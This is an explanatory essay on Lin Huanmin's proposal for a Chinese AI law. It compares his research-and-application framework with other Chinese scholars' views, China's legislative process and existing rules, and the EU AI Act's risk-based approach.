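# Lin Huanmin on How China Should Design an Artificial Intelligence Law

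## China's plans for an AI law and the dispute over a single statute

Lin Huanmin (林洹民) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence. The database entry for his 2024 article, *On the Basic Path of Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, lists him at the law school of the Central University of Finance and Economics. In the article, published in the China Law Society's journal *China Legal Science* (中国法学), he argues that a national AI law should not rest on risk management alone. He thinks the law should respect and promote AI research, and also govern AI once people build it into other activities, such as medicine or hiring.

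China had no single AI statute when Lin wrote, and it still has none in December 2026. It has narrower rules, and officials have made promises whose wording has changed almost every year since 2023. Chinese scholars disagree about whether and when one statute should replace the narrower rules.

### How a bill reaches the legislature

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee meets every couple of months and passes most statutes. Many of the bills come from the State Council, the cabinet, which sent the Standing Committee 60 between 2021 and 2025, according to a briefing by deputy justice minister Wu Zeng reported by Huanqiu in *China to Speed Up Research on Comprehensive Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI*. Over the same years, the State Council made or revised administrative regulations (行政法规) 165 times. These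 regulations rank below statutes and need no vote in the legislature.

A minister presents the cabinet's bill to the Standing Committee. In August 2026, for example, the justice minister He Rong explained a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on the State Council's behalf, according to Zhang Cong's (2026) People's Daily report on the committee's 24th session. The committee then normally reads a bill three times before voting. At the same session, a healthcare security bill reached its third reading and a bill against cross-border corruption had its first, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

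The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a plan every year. The State Council's plan covers what the government intends to draft, including regulations it can issue by itself, while the Standing Committee's plan is the legislature's timetable. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan has three tiers: 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions, 19 bills for a first reading, and a long list of preparatory projects (预备审议项目), which the legislature may take up if the drafting gets far enough. When the State Council's plan includes a law, ministries therefore start drafting it, but this does not put the draft before the legislature.

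In the 2026 plan, the Standing Committee also undertakes to pass a decision authorising a trial when a reform needs testing first, and to consider a new or amended law if the trial works. This part of the plan is closer to Lin's proposal than its short entry on AI is, because he wants an AI law to use authorising legislation, which grants another body the power to make or try out rules within set limits.

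### From a named law to "comprehensive legislation"

The State Council first listed an AI law in its yearly plan in June 2023, among the drafts it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The announcement came a few months after the release of ChatGPT and drew little notice, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The State Council listed the law again in May 2024.

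In May 2025 the State Council dropped the named law from its plan and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. The Standing Committee used the same general phrase in its own plan for that year. "Legislation" (立法) is a broader term than "law" (法), and a ministry can satisfy it with an administrative regulation or with amendments to existing statutes.

In 2026 officials partly returned to the idea of a general AI law. In March the Standing Committee promised in its annual work report to strengthen research on AI legislation (Global Times, 2026). The two yearly plans followed on 11 May, and Legal Daily's *China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of both. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for AI's healthy development. It also promised separate legislation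 on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security, and on important uses of AI.

The Standing Committee was more reserved, leaving AI out of both lists of bills due for a reading. It put AI among the preparatory projects, in the same clause as the tax system, support for agriculture and online violence. The relevant departments are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule deliberation "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议).

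In the summer, some Chinese media reported firmer plans for an AI law from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning agency. On 31 July IT Home ran the headline *NDRC: Will Speed Up the Legislative Process for the "AI Law"* (2026), and the Securities Times ran a similar one, *NDRC: Will Speed Up the Legislative Process for an AI Law*. But the remarks by NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi that IT Home printed under its headline are about risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so the headline is weak evidence that the named law was back on the agenda.

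A statement on 3 November by Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, carries more weight. Wang said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" (基础性综合性) legislation on AI, which would provide the main framework for a wider system of AI laws and regulations. Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin reported the statement in *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) and added that China still had no unified national statute devoted to AI. No official draft had appeared by early December. AI is in the lowest tier of the legislature's plan, so a first reading before the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

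### The rules already in force

The absence of a statute does not leave AI unregulated. Four sets of rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its partner ministries do most of the specific work:

- Under the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, services must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and services able to sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the regulator.
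- Under the provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, providers of tools for making synthetic faces, voices and scenes must label output that could mislead the public.
- Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must train their models on lawfully obtained data and must not infringe intellectual property.
- Under the labelling measures, in force since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

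General statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information also apply. In September 2025 the cybersecurity branch of the Ministry of Public Security found that a company selling training data had processed facial data without the required privacy impact assessment, and local police penalised the company. Procuratorate Daily describes the case in *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?* (2026).

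The weakness of the specialised rules is that they are only departmental rules (部门规章), one level below the State Council's regulations and two below statutes. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Procuratorate Daily, gave copyright as an example. A court can cite the generative AI measures when it reasons about a developer's duty of care or about industry standards, but it cannot use them as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a work or whether a developer has infringed copyright. That would require the legislature to amend the Copyright Law or the courts to issue further guidance.

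The Supreme People's Court filled some gaps on 7 September 2026 by publishing an opinion on how courts should decide disputes involving AI. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the opinion in CCTV News's *AI Disputes Now Have a Yardstick for Judgment* (2026). A party is liable only if it was at fault. Developers who release a system as open source can avoid liability, on the reasoning that they give it away and cannot control what others do with it. If a car with assisted driving crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller are each liable according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares cannot be determined.

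### Two choices that need keeping apart

Lawmakers who want to go further could pass a *comprehensive AI law*, a single national statute covering AI across all sectors. They could instead add *sectoral rules*, which deal separately with particular technologies, industries or uses, such as recommendation algorithms or medical AI. All four sets of rules above are sectoral, and so is the chapter on autonomous vehicles in the Road Traffic Safety Law revision now before the Standing Committee.

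The other choice is between two methods of regulation. Under a *risk management approach* (风险管理进路), regulators assess AI systems in advance, sort them by risk and set duties to match, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Officials therefore usually act before any harm occurs. Under a *rights-based approach*, people gain legal rights against those who develop or use AI. Their protection then depends largely on whether they know of these rights and can enforce them.

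The two choices are independent, although writers often treat them as one because the EU's statute is both comprehensive and organised by risk. For example, Ding Xiaodong (2024), in *The Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Risk*, wants China to regulate AI risk, but by industry, sector and existing legal relationship. The rules would apply mainly to those who use AI or to the products that contain it. Developers would largely regulate themselves except where national security or major public safety is at stake, and companies that cause harm would face tort claims. Wang Tianfan (2024), in *Choosing a Path for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers combining rules that apply across all sectors with rules specific to one.

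### The dispute over a single statute

By mid-2024, opinion among Chinese scholars was moving towards an AI statute. One group of experts, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), had published a draft called the Model Law, and another had published the Scholars' Draft. The editors of a Beihang University journal called faster legislation the mainstream view in their introduction to a 2024 symposium, *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues. They added that the law's aims, structure and rules remained in dispute.

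Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, one of the group behind the Scholars' Draft, favours a light structure. Zhang (2024), in *What Kind of Artificial Intelligence Law Does China Need?*, proposes a statute of general provisions (总则式), a term that recalls the general part that opens China's Civil Code. The law would aim to promote AI development. It would state principles and set up the main institutions, and lawmakers would improve the system step by step. Zhang favours this approach because AI is still changing and China needs room to adapt to international competition and cooperation.

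In *Mode Selection and System Expansion of China's Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) of Zhejiang University argue for a broader system of three laws. They note that the government had already put AI legislation in its 2023 plan, and conclude that research should turn from whether to legislate to how. They find two models abroad, one unified and vertical, the other a dispersed grid, and propose a third for China, with a basic law as the trunk and an industrial promotion law and a technical standards law as its branches. Together, the three laws would cover risk, growth and standards.

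Zhou Hanhua of the CASS Institute of Law opposed a single statute most plainly, so opinion within CASS was divided. In *On the Positioning of China's Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Zhou (2024) proposes that each branch of law make, amend, repeal and interpret its own rules as problems arise, including by removing existing rules that hold AI back. He argues for small steps because a "one-size-fits-all" statute could do damage that is hard to reverse. Mei Xiaying argued in 2025 that it was too early for a statute. Wang Yi, by contrast, called in 2026 for a dedicated law built on trust.

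Zhou's argument is strong against a statute full of detailed duties and prohibitions, because amending a national law is slow and a firm that has abandoned a product may not return to it. The argument is much weaker against Zhang's version, which would leave most of the detail to later rules. But a law of principles may settle very little. Zhi Zhenfeng, another CASS scholar, made this complaint about comprehensive statutes in the Legal Daily interview, saying that a law meant to cover everything can end up as empty principles.

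Zhi argues that China should write sectoral rules first and a unified law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules have worked in practice. Court cases and local or experimental laws would meanwhile supply the evidence. Some of that evidence is arriving from local legislatures. *Local Governments Explore the Way on AI Legislation* (2026), published in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, describes their AI laws as early trials for later national rules. Zhi gives no test for when his conditions are met, though, and a technology that keeps changing could postpone the unified law indefinitely. He also concedes part of the case for a statute, because he wants the duties on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment raised from departmental rules to a higher legal rank.

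In October 2026, four institutes of Zhejiang University, including the law school where Hu and Hong wrote their article, published version 1.0 of an expert draft AI law. It addresses disputes such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission and who is responsible for a chatbot's errors. Scholars who spoke to Caixin for *Zhejiang University Publishes Its Proposed AI Law* (2026) said the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Those complaints concern the existing sectoral rules as much as any future statute, and they are a reason for consolidation that does not depend on AI being new.

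Lin is among the scholars who ask how to legislate. In his abstract, he calls the choice of path the central question of AI legislation. He takes "the AI law" as a given there and considers what kind of law it should be, without arguing against Zhou or Mei that China needs one. Zhang, like Hu and Hong, is largely concerned with how to arrange the provisions. Lin is concerned with the theory behind them, and holds that no single theory can guide the whole law because AI research and AI use call for different treatment. Hu and Hong would give industrial promotion its own statute, while Lin would have one law both promote research and govern use.

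Lin's proposal partly addresses Zhou's fear of irreversible mistakes. The part of the law on AI use would set out abstract rights and duties that can be adapted to different settings, and regulators would adjust their methods as trials produced results. How far that would reassure Zhou depends on how much the statute fixed in advance. Lin begins, however, by criticizing the EU's risk management approach, which he writes is not the "natural choice" (当然选择) for an AI law.

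## Lin's case against making risk management the basis of the law

In the abstract, Lin argues against basing the law on risk management because risks are hard to assess and hard to classify, and because the approach lets harm happen. The EU's AI Act is the best-known law built on risk management, so it is the natural test of all three objections.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it took effect on 1 August 2024, according to Ching-Fu Lin's (2025) *Institutional Design, Normative Content and Governance Limits of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act has four risk tiers and separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

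| Category | What puts a system there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A listed practice, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | A safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use such as hiring or credit scoring | Checks before sale and duties afterwards |
| Limited risk | Direct contact with people, or synthetic content | Disclosure that AI is involved |
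| Minimal risk | Everything else, such as spam filters | Almost nothing |
| General-purpose models | Ability to do many different tasks | Documentation, and more for the most powerful models |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, so the company must set up a risk management process, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. The company then assesses its own compliance, since most listed uses don't require an outside inspector. It attaches the EU's CE mark of conformity and registers the software. After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents. The employer also has duties, including human oversight.

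The company can also argue that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company makes and documents this judgement itself. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants on their personal traits would not qualify.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must also test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

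### Whether anyone can assess the risks

Song Hualin (2025), an administrative lawyer at Nankai University, defends sorting by risk in *On Bringing Tiered and Categorised Risk Regulation under the Rule of Law*. He uses the standard definition of risk, which is the total damage a hazard would cause multiplied by the probability that it occurs in a given period. His examples show where sorting by risk works well. Chinese inspectors, for instance, grade underground mines by awarding up to 30 points for inherent risk, 30 for safety equipment, 25 for safety management, 15 for staff and 12 for positive incentives. Mining has a long record of accidents against which to check these weights.

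A new hiring model has no comparable record, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the damage when it unfairly rejects someone. These problems are probably much of what Lin means by difficulty in assessing risk, though his abstract does not say so. Ding makes a related complaint about the AI Act, which covers both the risk that a product injures someone and the risk to fundamental rights. He finds this division reasonable but says it creates internal tension, and he calls the Act's risk grading unscientific and rigid.

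In a footnote, Wang Yi cites Lin's article on algorithm filing for the argument that large language models keep evolving, so regulators learn little about what an algorithm later becomes from a filing that records it at one moment. The same would be true of a single risk assessment done before release.

Song answers that the initial risk grade need not be right. He proposes that the legislature state broad criteria and that agencies write the detailed grades and change them as knowledge improves. The AI Act already works partly like this, because the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list or remove them without a new statute. But agencies need evidence to revise the grades, and much of it comes from systems already in use. Song also concedes that detailed lists, which are the easiest rules to apply, are hard to change.

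Still, Lin's objection that risk is hard to assess also applies to courts, which have to consider how likely and how serious the harm was when deciding whether a developer was careless. A court has a concrete case to examine, but only after the damage is done. The difficulty of assessing risk is a good reason not to fix risk grades in a statute, but a weaker reason not to assess risk at all.

### Where a general-purpose model belongs

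The second objection has better evidence, because the EU ran into the problem while drafting its law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems largely by intended purpose. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Ching-Fu Lin describes as a challenge to the planned framework, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Chinese scholars count the resulting categories differently. Ding lists four tiers and treats large models as a special case, while Wang Tianfan makes general-purpose models the fourth category.

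It is hard to classify a general-purpose model by purpose because it has no single one. The same chatbot can suggest recipes and rank job applicants. Under the AI Act, someone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of its provider. That makes sense for a software company building a recruitment product, but much less for a small employer who pastes CVs into a chatbot and has no access to the training data. The threshold of 10^25 calculations avoids the question of purpose, but it measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do and doesn't show who will use it.

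An obvious reply is to regulate mainly how a model is used rather than the model itself, as Ding's sector-by-sector rules would do. Ding blames the EU's difficulties on its pursuit of uniform rules for AI risk, and would also treat public authorities differently from companies. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, also want regulation to adjust to the setting, so that it is neither too strict nor too loose.

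Ding's proposal partly resembles the EU's law, since most of the EU's high-risk list is already a list of uses. The main difference is that the EU places most obligations on the company that supplies the system, while Ding would regulate the hospital or bank that uses AI, or the product they buy. Ding's approach solves the problem of unknown purposes, because a hospital knows what it uses a model for. But a fault in a widely used model can reappear in hundreds of products, and a hospital would struggle to find it. Since Ding would leave developers largely to regulate themselves, officials might never look for such faults.

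Wang Yi would keep three general risk tiers but vary the rules within each. Medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing would both count as high-risk, but diagnosis would need secure data and explainable results, while sentencing would need a stricter fairness review and clear lines of responsibility. This would make the tiers less rigid, but general-purpose models would still have to be assigned a tier before anyone knew where they would be used.

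In *China's Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, an essay in the journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun Xiaoxia (2026) of Zhejiang University objects to starting from a list of risks at all. Sun thinks people commit a version of the conjunction fallacy when they picture bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, since several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur. Sun expects lawmakers who start from such a picture to regulate too defensively.

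Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence (智能) into its two characters. *Neng* (能) is what a system can do and how fast, and *zhi* (智) is its capacity to understand, explain, judge and correct itself. A system becomes dangerous when the two do not match each other or the task. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain itself may be fairly harmless in a game, but not in a hospital or a court. Sun therefore wants the law to classify AI by maturity as well as by setting. In his view, the EU considers only the setting and the effects on rights, and so regulates immature systems too heavily and highly autonomous ones too lightly.

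That criticism is a little unfair to the AI Act, whose systemic-risk category is meant to cover models with unusually strong capabilities. Sun's alternative also brings back the assessment problem. He admits that deciding when a system has reached *zhi* is among the hardest questions in the field, and proposes to judge it from outward signs such as explainability. He also keeps a good deal of risk regulation, encouraging experiments in low-risk settings and calling for more testing, audits and supervision in high-risk ones. His essay is better read as a case for adding a second measure to the tiers than for abolishing them.

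### Harm that the law accepts

Lin's third objection is the most serious. His abstract uses a strong verb, 放任, which in China's Criminal Law describes a person who foresees a harmful result and lets it happen. If Lin intends that sense, he is accusing regulators of more than missing some harms, because sorting risks means deciding in advance which harms to tolerate.

Song's defence largely concedes this. He argues that the state has limited means and should not try to remove every risk, so officials must decide which risks to tolerate. Low risks get low priority, and he lists their neglect among the method's weaknesses. Small losses can add up, but a pricing algorithm that slightly overcharges each of ten million customers might never be placed in a high-risk tier.

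A system that has passed every check can also cause harm. Hiring software may reject a job applicant even though its paperwork is in order. The AI Act lets her complain to the authorities and may entitle her to an explanation of the decision, but it does not give her a claim for compensation.

The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski has studied this gap most closely. Her *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes US and EU lawmakers converging on risk regulation and aims to expose its shortcomings. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she explains that the approach appeals to lawmakers because AI harms are hard to litigate. They tend to be systemic and large-scale, their causes are difficult to prove, and some have not happened yet. But risk regulation brings what she calls "policy baggage". Regulators assume that people will build and use a system and ask how to improve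 it, giving too little attention to whether anyone should use it at all. The version now applied to AI is also light-touch. In a passage quoted by the AI company Imbue, she writes that it centres on impact assessments and companies' internal efforts to reduce risk, and largely leaves out tort liability and individual rights.

Kaminski and Lin therefore find some of the same things missing, but Kaminski thinks regulators should consider more precautionary rules, while Lin wants the law to promote AI research. The AI Act is a partial exception to Kaminski's criticism, because its first tier forbids some uses outright.

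Defenders of risk management can reply that a statute on safety checks need not provide compensation, because liability law does that. In the EU, liability law does provide some of this compensation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, people can claim for injury or property damage caused by defective software without proving fault. But the directive does not cover discrimination, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

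In China the reply faces a problem of proof, because the Supreme People's Court requires fault for liability and, as Wang Yi points out, victims often cannot show what went wrong inside an opaque system. Wang suggests presuming fault at the design stage and relying mainly on strict liability, which requires no fault, once a system is in public use.

Xu Rongling (2025) warns in *Conflicts and Corrections in the Attribution Logic of Tort Liability Legislation for Artificial Intelligence* against setting liability by risk tier, which he thinks confuses administrative law with tort law. But he also holds that private claims control AI risks poorly, because the harm may be severe, those responsible may well avoid being sued, and information is expensive to obtain. Liability is therefore a real answer to Lin where losses are identifiable, but a poor one where harm is spread thinly or hard to trace.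 The new rights Lin relies on have the same problem, because they are of little use to people who cannot prove a breach.

### What the EU's postponement shows

The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. In 2024, Wang Tianfan had named standard-setting and high costs among the Act's problems.

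The delay gives Lin's third objection some support, because companies can sell hiring and credit-scoring systems without the Act's main safeguards for 16 months longer than planned. It supports his other two objections much less. The EU kept the risk tiers, and late standards do not prove that regulators cannot assess or classify risk. A law based on rights could also be delayed.

The same amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI apps that produce fake nude images of people. Lawmakers can evidently revise the tiers, as Song says they should, but they made this revision long after the harm began. Such apps had been available since at least 2019.

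### What Lin concludes

Lin's conclusion is narrower than his objections might suggest. In the Chinese abstract he denies only that risk management is the natural choice for an AI law, and in the English abstract he denies only that it is "a perfect choice". A lawmaker could accept either statement and still ban some uses of AI or require safety tests for others. Lin rejects a law guided by a single theory. Zhao Jingwu (2024) reaches a similar view with a focus on innovation in *On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of Artificial Intelligence Law*, arguing that risk prevention needs to be combined with market incentives and secure resources for research.

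Lin's preferred tools can also be combined with risk tiers. *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the De-risking Principle* (Huang Hai and Wang Shuai, 2024) proposes that China classify AI and match duties to each class, and that it also copy the EU's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. Lin appears willing to keep some existing regulatory procedures. In Wang Yi's account of Lin's article, companies would still file their algorithms with regulators, but after release, so that filing does not become de facto approval. Regulators could then monitor how the models change.

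## Lin's rules for AI research and AI use

Lin bases his own proposal on the claim that AI, unlike earlier scientific and technological activities, is both a *specialised technology* (专精科技) and an *enabling technology* (赋能科技). A specialised technology is a field in which experts do research and develop new methods. An enabling technology is one that other people build into their own work, as a hospital does with diagnostic software. Lin therefore rejects a single guiding theory and argues that the statute should be a *science and technology law* (科技法) for research and an *application law* (应用法) for use.

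### From two activities to one statute

Lin's distinction between AI research and AI use only requires that the two raise different legal problems. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI differs from all earlier technology, which is doubtful. Electrical engineering is also an expert field, and electricity runs hospitals and factories. A researcher who tries a new training method in a laboratory usually affects few outsiders and understands the method better than any official, while a bank that uses the finished model to refuse loans affects thousands of people who had no say in its use.

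The problems of using AI also vary by application. Zheng Zhifeng, a contributor to the 2024 Beihang symposium, likewise calls AI an enabling technology. Zheng points out that self-driving cars raise questions about accident liability, face recognition about data compliance, and generative AI about copyright. An AI law could not answer all of these, so Zheng would have it refer many of them to other statutes.

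None of this shows that one statute should hold both sets of rules. Hu and Hong have similar aims but would write separate laws. Lawmakers could equally amend the existing Law on the Progress of Science and Technology to cover research and leave use to sectoral rules. The better reason for a single statute is that the same model passes from research into use, and two laws drafted by different ministries could leave a gap at that point or cover it twice. The opening articles of the Scholars' Draft, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also put development, provision and use under one law.

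Wang Yi rejects the other half of the inference and argues that one purpose, building trust, can coordinate efficiency, safety and innovation. Trust is a vague guide to whether a laboratory needs permission for an experiment, so lawmakers would still need different rules for research and use. But Wang's proposal does reveal a gap in Lin's. If developers want to train a model on patients' records, promoting research conflicts with protecting the patients, and Lin's two roles do not determine which should prevail.

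### What research would gain

Lin wants the science and technology part of the law to do three things. The first is to respect scientific autonomy, which ordinarily means that researchers choose their own questions and methods. His abstract lists no exemptions, but Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law proposes one that would fit. Han would separate research from development, which the usual Chinese term for R&D (研发) combines. The AI law would cover development aimed at a product or service but not pure research. Otherwise, Han argues, university laboratories would have to carry out the risk assessments and data-quality checks meant for companies.

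The purpose of research can change. Han's test depends partly on whether a product eventually reaches other people, which a laboratory may not know when it starts. The law could impose the duties at release and require the developer to document the earlier work then. This would protect most academic research, but it would miss harm before release. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software could damage outside systems during a test. A research exemption therefore needs a limit based on what the experiment could do, even if the laboratory never plans to sell anything. That limit would require some risk assessment in the part of the law where Lin most wants freedom.

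Lin's second aim is to make ethics part of research itself (内化). China has had trial rules on ethics review since December 2023. Universities, institutes and companies working in ethically sensitive fields must set up review committees, and outside experts must re-examine some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Companies told the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, that they struggled to distinguish this review from the assessment of large models. Cheng Ying, who works at the institute, wants the law to set up a single system.

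Merging the two would save work, but it would leave open who should check the researchers. Scientists are well placed to notice problems in their own experiments, but they also have reasons to approve those experiments. A company's own committee depends on the company for its budget. For ethics review to be more than an endorsement of what researchers already want, someone outside the laboratory needs access to at least the riskier projects, even though this would somewhat reduce researchers' autonomy.

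The third aim is to remove institutional barriers (制度壁垒) and write rules that promote development. Lin does not name the barriers in the abstract, but Cheng's account of training data gives a plausible example. In 2024, Cheng found that Chinese developers trained large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Domestic datasets drew mainly on local government portals and major news sites, because intellectual property rules made it hard to gather commercial data or academic collections such as CNKI, China's main database of scholarly articles.

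Cheng would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use is transformative, leaves the normal use of the work unaffected and does not unreasonably harm the author. Authors would keep their right to be named. This would help developers by limiting a right they experience as a barrier, such as an illustrator's right to refuse or to charge. "Promotion" in this case means shifting a burden from developers to authors, and lawmakers would have to justify it as they would any other limit on a right.

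Zhao Jingwu would go further and centre the statute on promotion, calling it an "AI Technology Promotion Law" (人工智能技术促进法). Zhao argues that risk rules define for companies which uses are illegal and so keep innovation from going in the wrong direction, but do not themselves produce innovation. Market incentives act on it more directly, through talent, money and the rewards for results. But markets also fail, so the state has to guarantee some of the resources.

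In the Beihang symposium, Zhao and Zhou Ruijue describe three such failures. A company without serious competitors has little reason to improve its product. A company with a huge user base can release an inferior version to capture the cheaper end of the market as well. Early entrants can keep later ones from resources that everyone needs. Zhao and Zhou want the state to support basic research on algorithms at universities and train specialists. They also see barriers in how the state administers science and evaluates research results.

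This is more specific than anything in Lin's abstract, and it identifies a danger that a general duty to "promote AI" would not address, since subsidies could easily strengthen the companies that already dominate. Chinese lawmakers can also do more about data than about computing power, because no Chinese statute can lift foreign export controls on chips. Zhao keeps risk prevention as one of the law's three elements, but none of the three does much for people harmed by a company's use of AI, whom Lin's second role is meant to help.

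### When a tool takes on another function

Lin thinks the application law should deal with "functional alienation" (功能异化), which he attributes to the settings in which people use AI. Translators use the Chinese word for alienation (异化) for Marx's concept, but lawyers also use it more loosely for something that departs from its purpose or turns against it. On the most natural reading, Lin means that in a new setting, AI can acquire a function nobody designed it for. For instance, a model built to predict text ends up screening job applicants once an employer rejects people on its advice. The model hasn't changed, so testing it again in the laboratory might find nothing wrong.

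Lin's first tool is a set of abstract rights and duties, especially new kinds of rights. He argues that the priority of values varies by setting and that a flexible legal framework can accommodate this. In an emergency ward, a fast and accurate answer may matter more than a full explanation. A rejected job applicant can wait a week for an answer but has a strong interest in equal treatment and in knowing the reasons. A broadly worded right lets a court weigh the interests in each case, whereas a statute that fixed one order of priority would be wrong for one of them.

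Lin's abstract does not name any of the new rights, but they would have to improve on existing ones. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their interests and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

Scholars still disagree about what this provision should do. In *The Legitimacy and Realization of Right to Refusing Solely Automated Decision-making*, Wang Yuan (2022) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" should be a duty of the organisation that processes the data rather than a right of the individual. A company with this duty must have someone check its decisions even if nobody complains, whereas a right depends on someone objecting.

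A later article on automated decisions by government, *The Justification and Application of the Right to Refuse Automated Decisions in Intelligent Administration* (2025), calls the provision crude and inflexible and says its threshold of "major impact" still needs a definition. A company that filters CVs with software therefore has to guess whether the law applies, and two courts could reach different answers. Adding more rights of this kind would increase that uncertainty.

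Lin could reply that civil law has always contained broad terms, such as good faith, and that courts define them case by case. But courts need a steady supply of cases to do this. Patients injured by a wrong diagnosis may well sue, while rejected job applicants rarely know enough to try, so the right would stay vague longest in hiring. Lawmakers could keep the right abstract and add a few presumptions, such as that a job rejection always counts as a major impact. Lin mentions duties alongside rights, so his plan would also allow them to pair each right with a duty that applies even when no one complains.

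### How the rules would change

Lin's other tool for AI in use is *experimentalist governance* (实验主义治理), in which regulators try provisional rules, review the results and revise the rules. Xu Lei of Nanjing Agricultural University sets out the method in *Experimentalist Governance* (2026), drawing on the work of Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. A central body sets broad goals and ways of measuring progress. Local bodies or companies then pursue the goals in their own way, report their results and compare them with those of others. The central body revises the goals and rules, and the cycle starts again.

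Lin proposes using regulatory sandboxes and authorising legislation. A sandbox is a supervised trial, and authorising legislation provides the power to run it. An agency can relax its own departmental rules, but it cannot exempt a company from a statute such as the Personal Information Protection Law. In *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, Luo and Hong therefore see two secure legal bases for a sandbox. The NPC or its Standing Committee could pass a decision authorising it, or lawmakers could write it into a unified AI law.

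The Legislation Law already provides for such decisions. The NPC or its Standing Committee may adjust or suspend parts of a statute on a particular matter, for a set period and within a set scope. Afterwards they can amend the statute, extend the trial or bring the old provisions back into force. They can also authorise the State Council to make regulations where no statute exists yet. This authorisation normally lasts at most five years and cannot cover matters such as crimes and punishments.

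Luo and Hong would open a sandbox to projects that are substantially innovative, mature enough to test, in the public interest, intended for the domestic market and in need of risk regulation, with some preference for small companies. Exemptions would depend on the time, the setting and the type of user. A company leaving the sandbox would have to deal properly with the data it had collected and write a report with the regulator. Luo and Hong doubt that one uniform sandbox would suit every use of AI, which fits Lin's point about settings.

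In Xu's account, the regulator has the company adjust its model or service after an ordinary warning, but a serious warning forces the project out of the sandbox. Trial participants must give informed consent, separately or in writing if the risk is high, and may leave at any time without giving a reason.

China has done parts of this for years. Xu counts 17 national test zones for automated driving, with more than 35,000 kilometres of open test roads and over 10,000 permits. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models with "level 3" automation, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver takes over when asked. The approvals limit the cars to certain speeds and to certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. In finance, Beijing began using sandboxes in December 2019, and little more than a year later ten places had put 93 projects into them.

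These figures show that Chinese regulators can run large trials, but kilometres and permits do not measure what the regulators learned. Whether the rules changed afterwards is better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* traces pilots in driving and finance that moved from local experiments to national standards, and the autonomous-vehicle chapter in the Road Traffic Safety Law revision also followed years of trials. Deng Jianpeng and Ma Wenjie (2024), in *Optimising the "Case-by-Case" Model of AI Governance*, want formal evaluations of AI rules so that such changes happen regularly. Without these evaluations, a trial can easily become a way to let a favoured product onto the market.

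Xu acknowledges the other weaknesses. Companies may hide risks or select flattering data to launch sooner. Small firms often cannot afford to take part, so the results may apply best to large ones. A new version of a model can also make earlier results useless. This last problem affects Lin's plan more than road testing, because language models change faster than traffic does.

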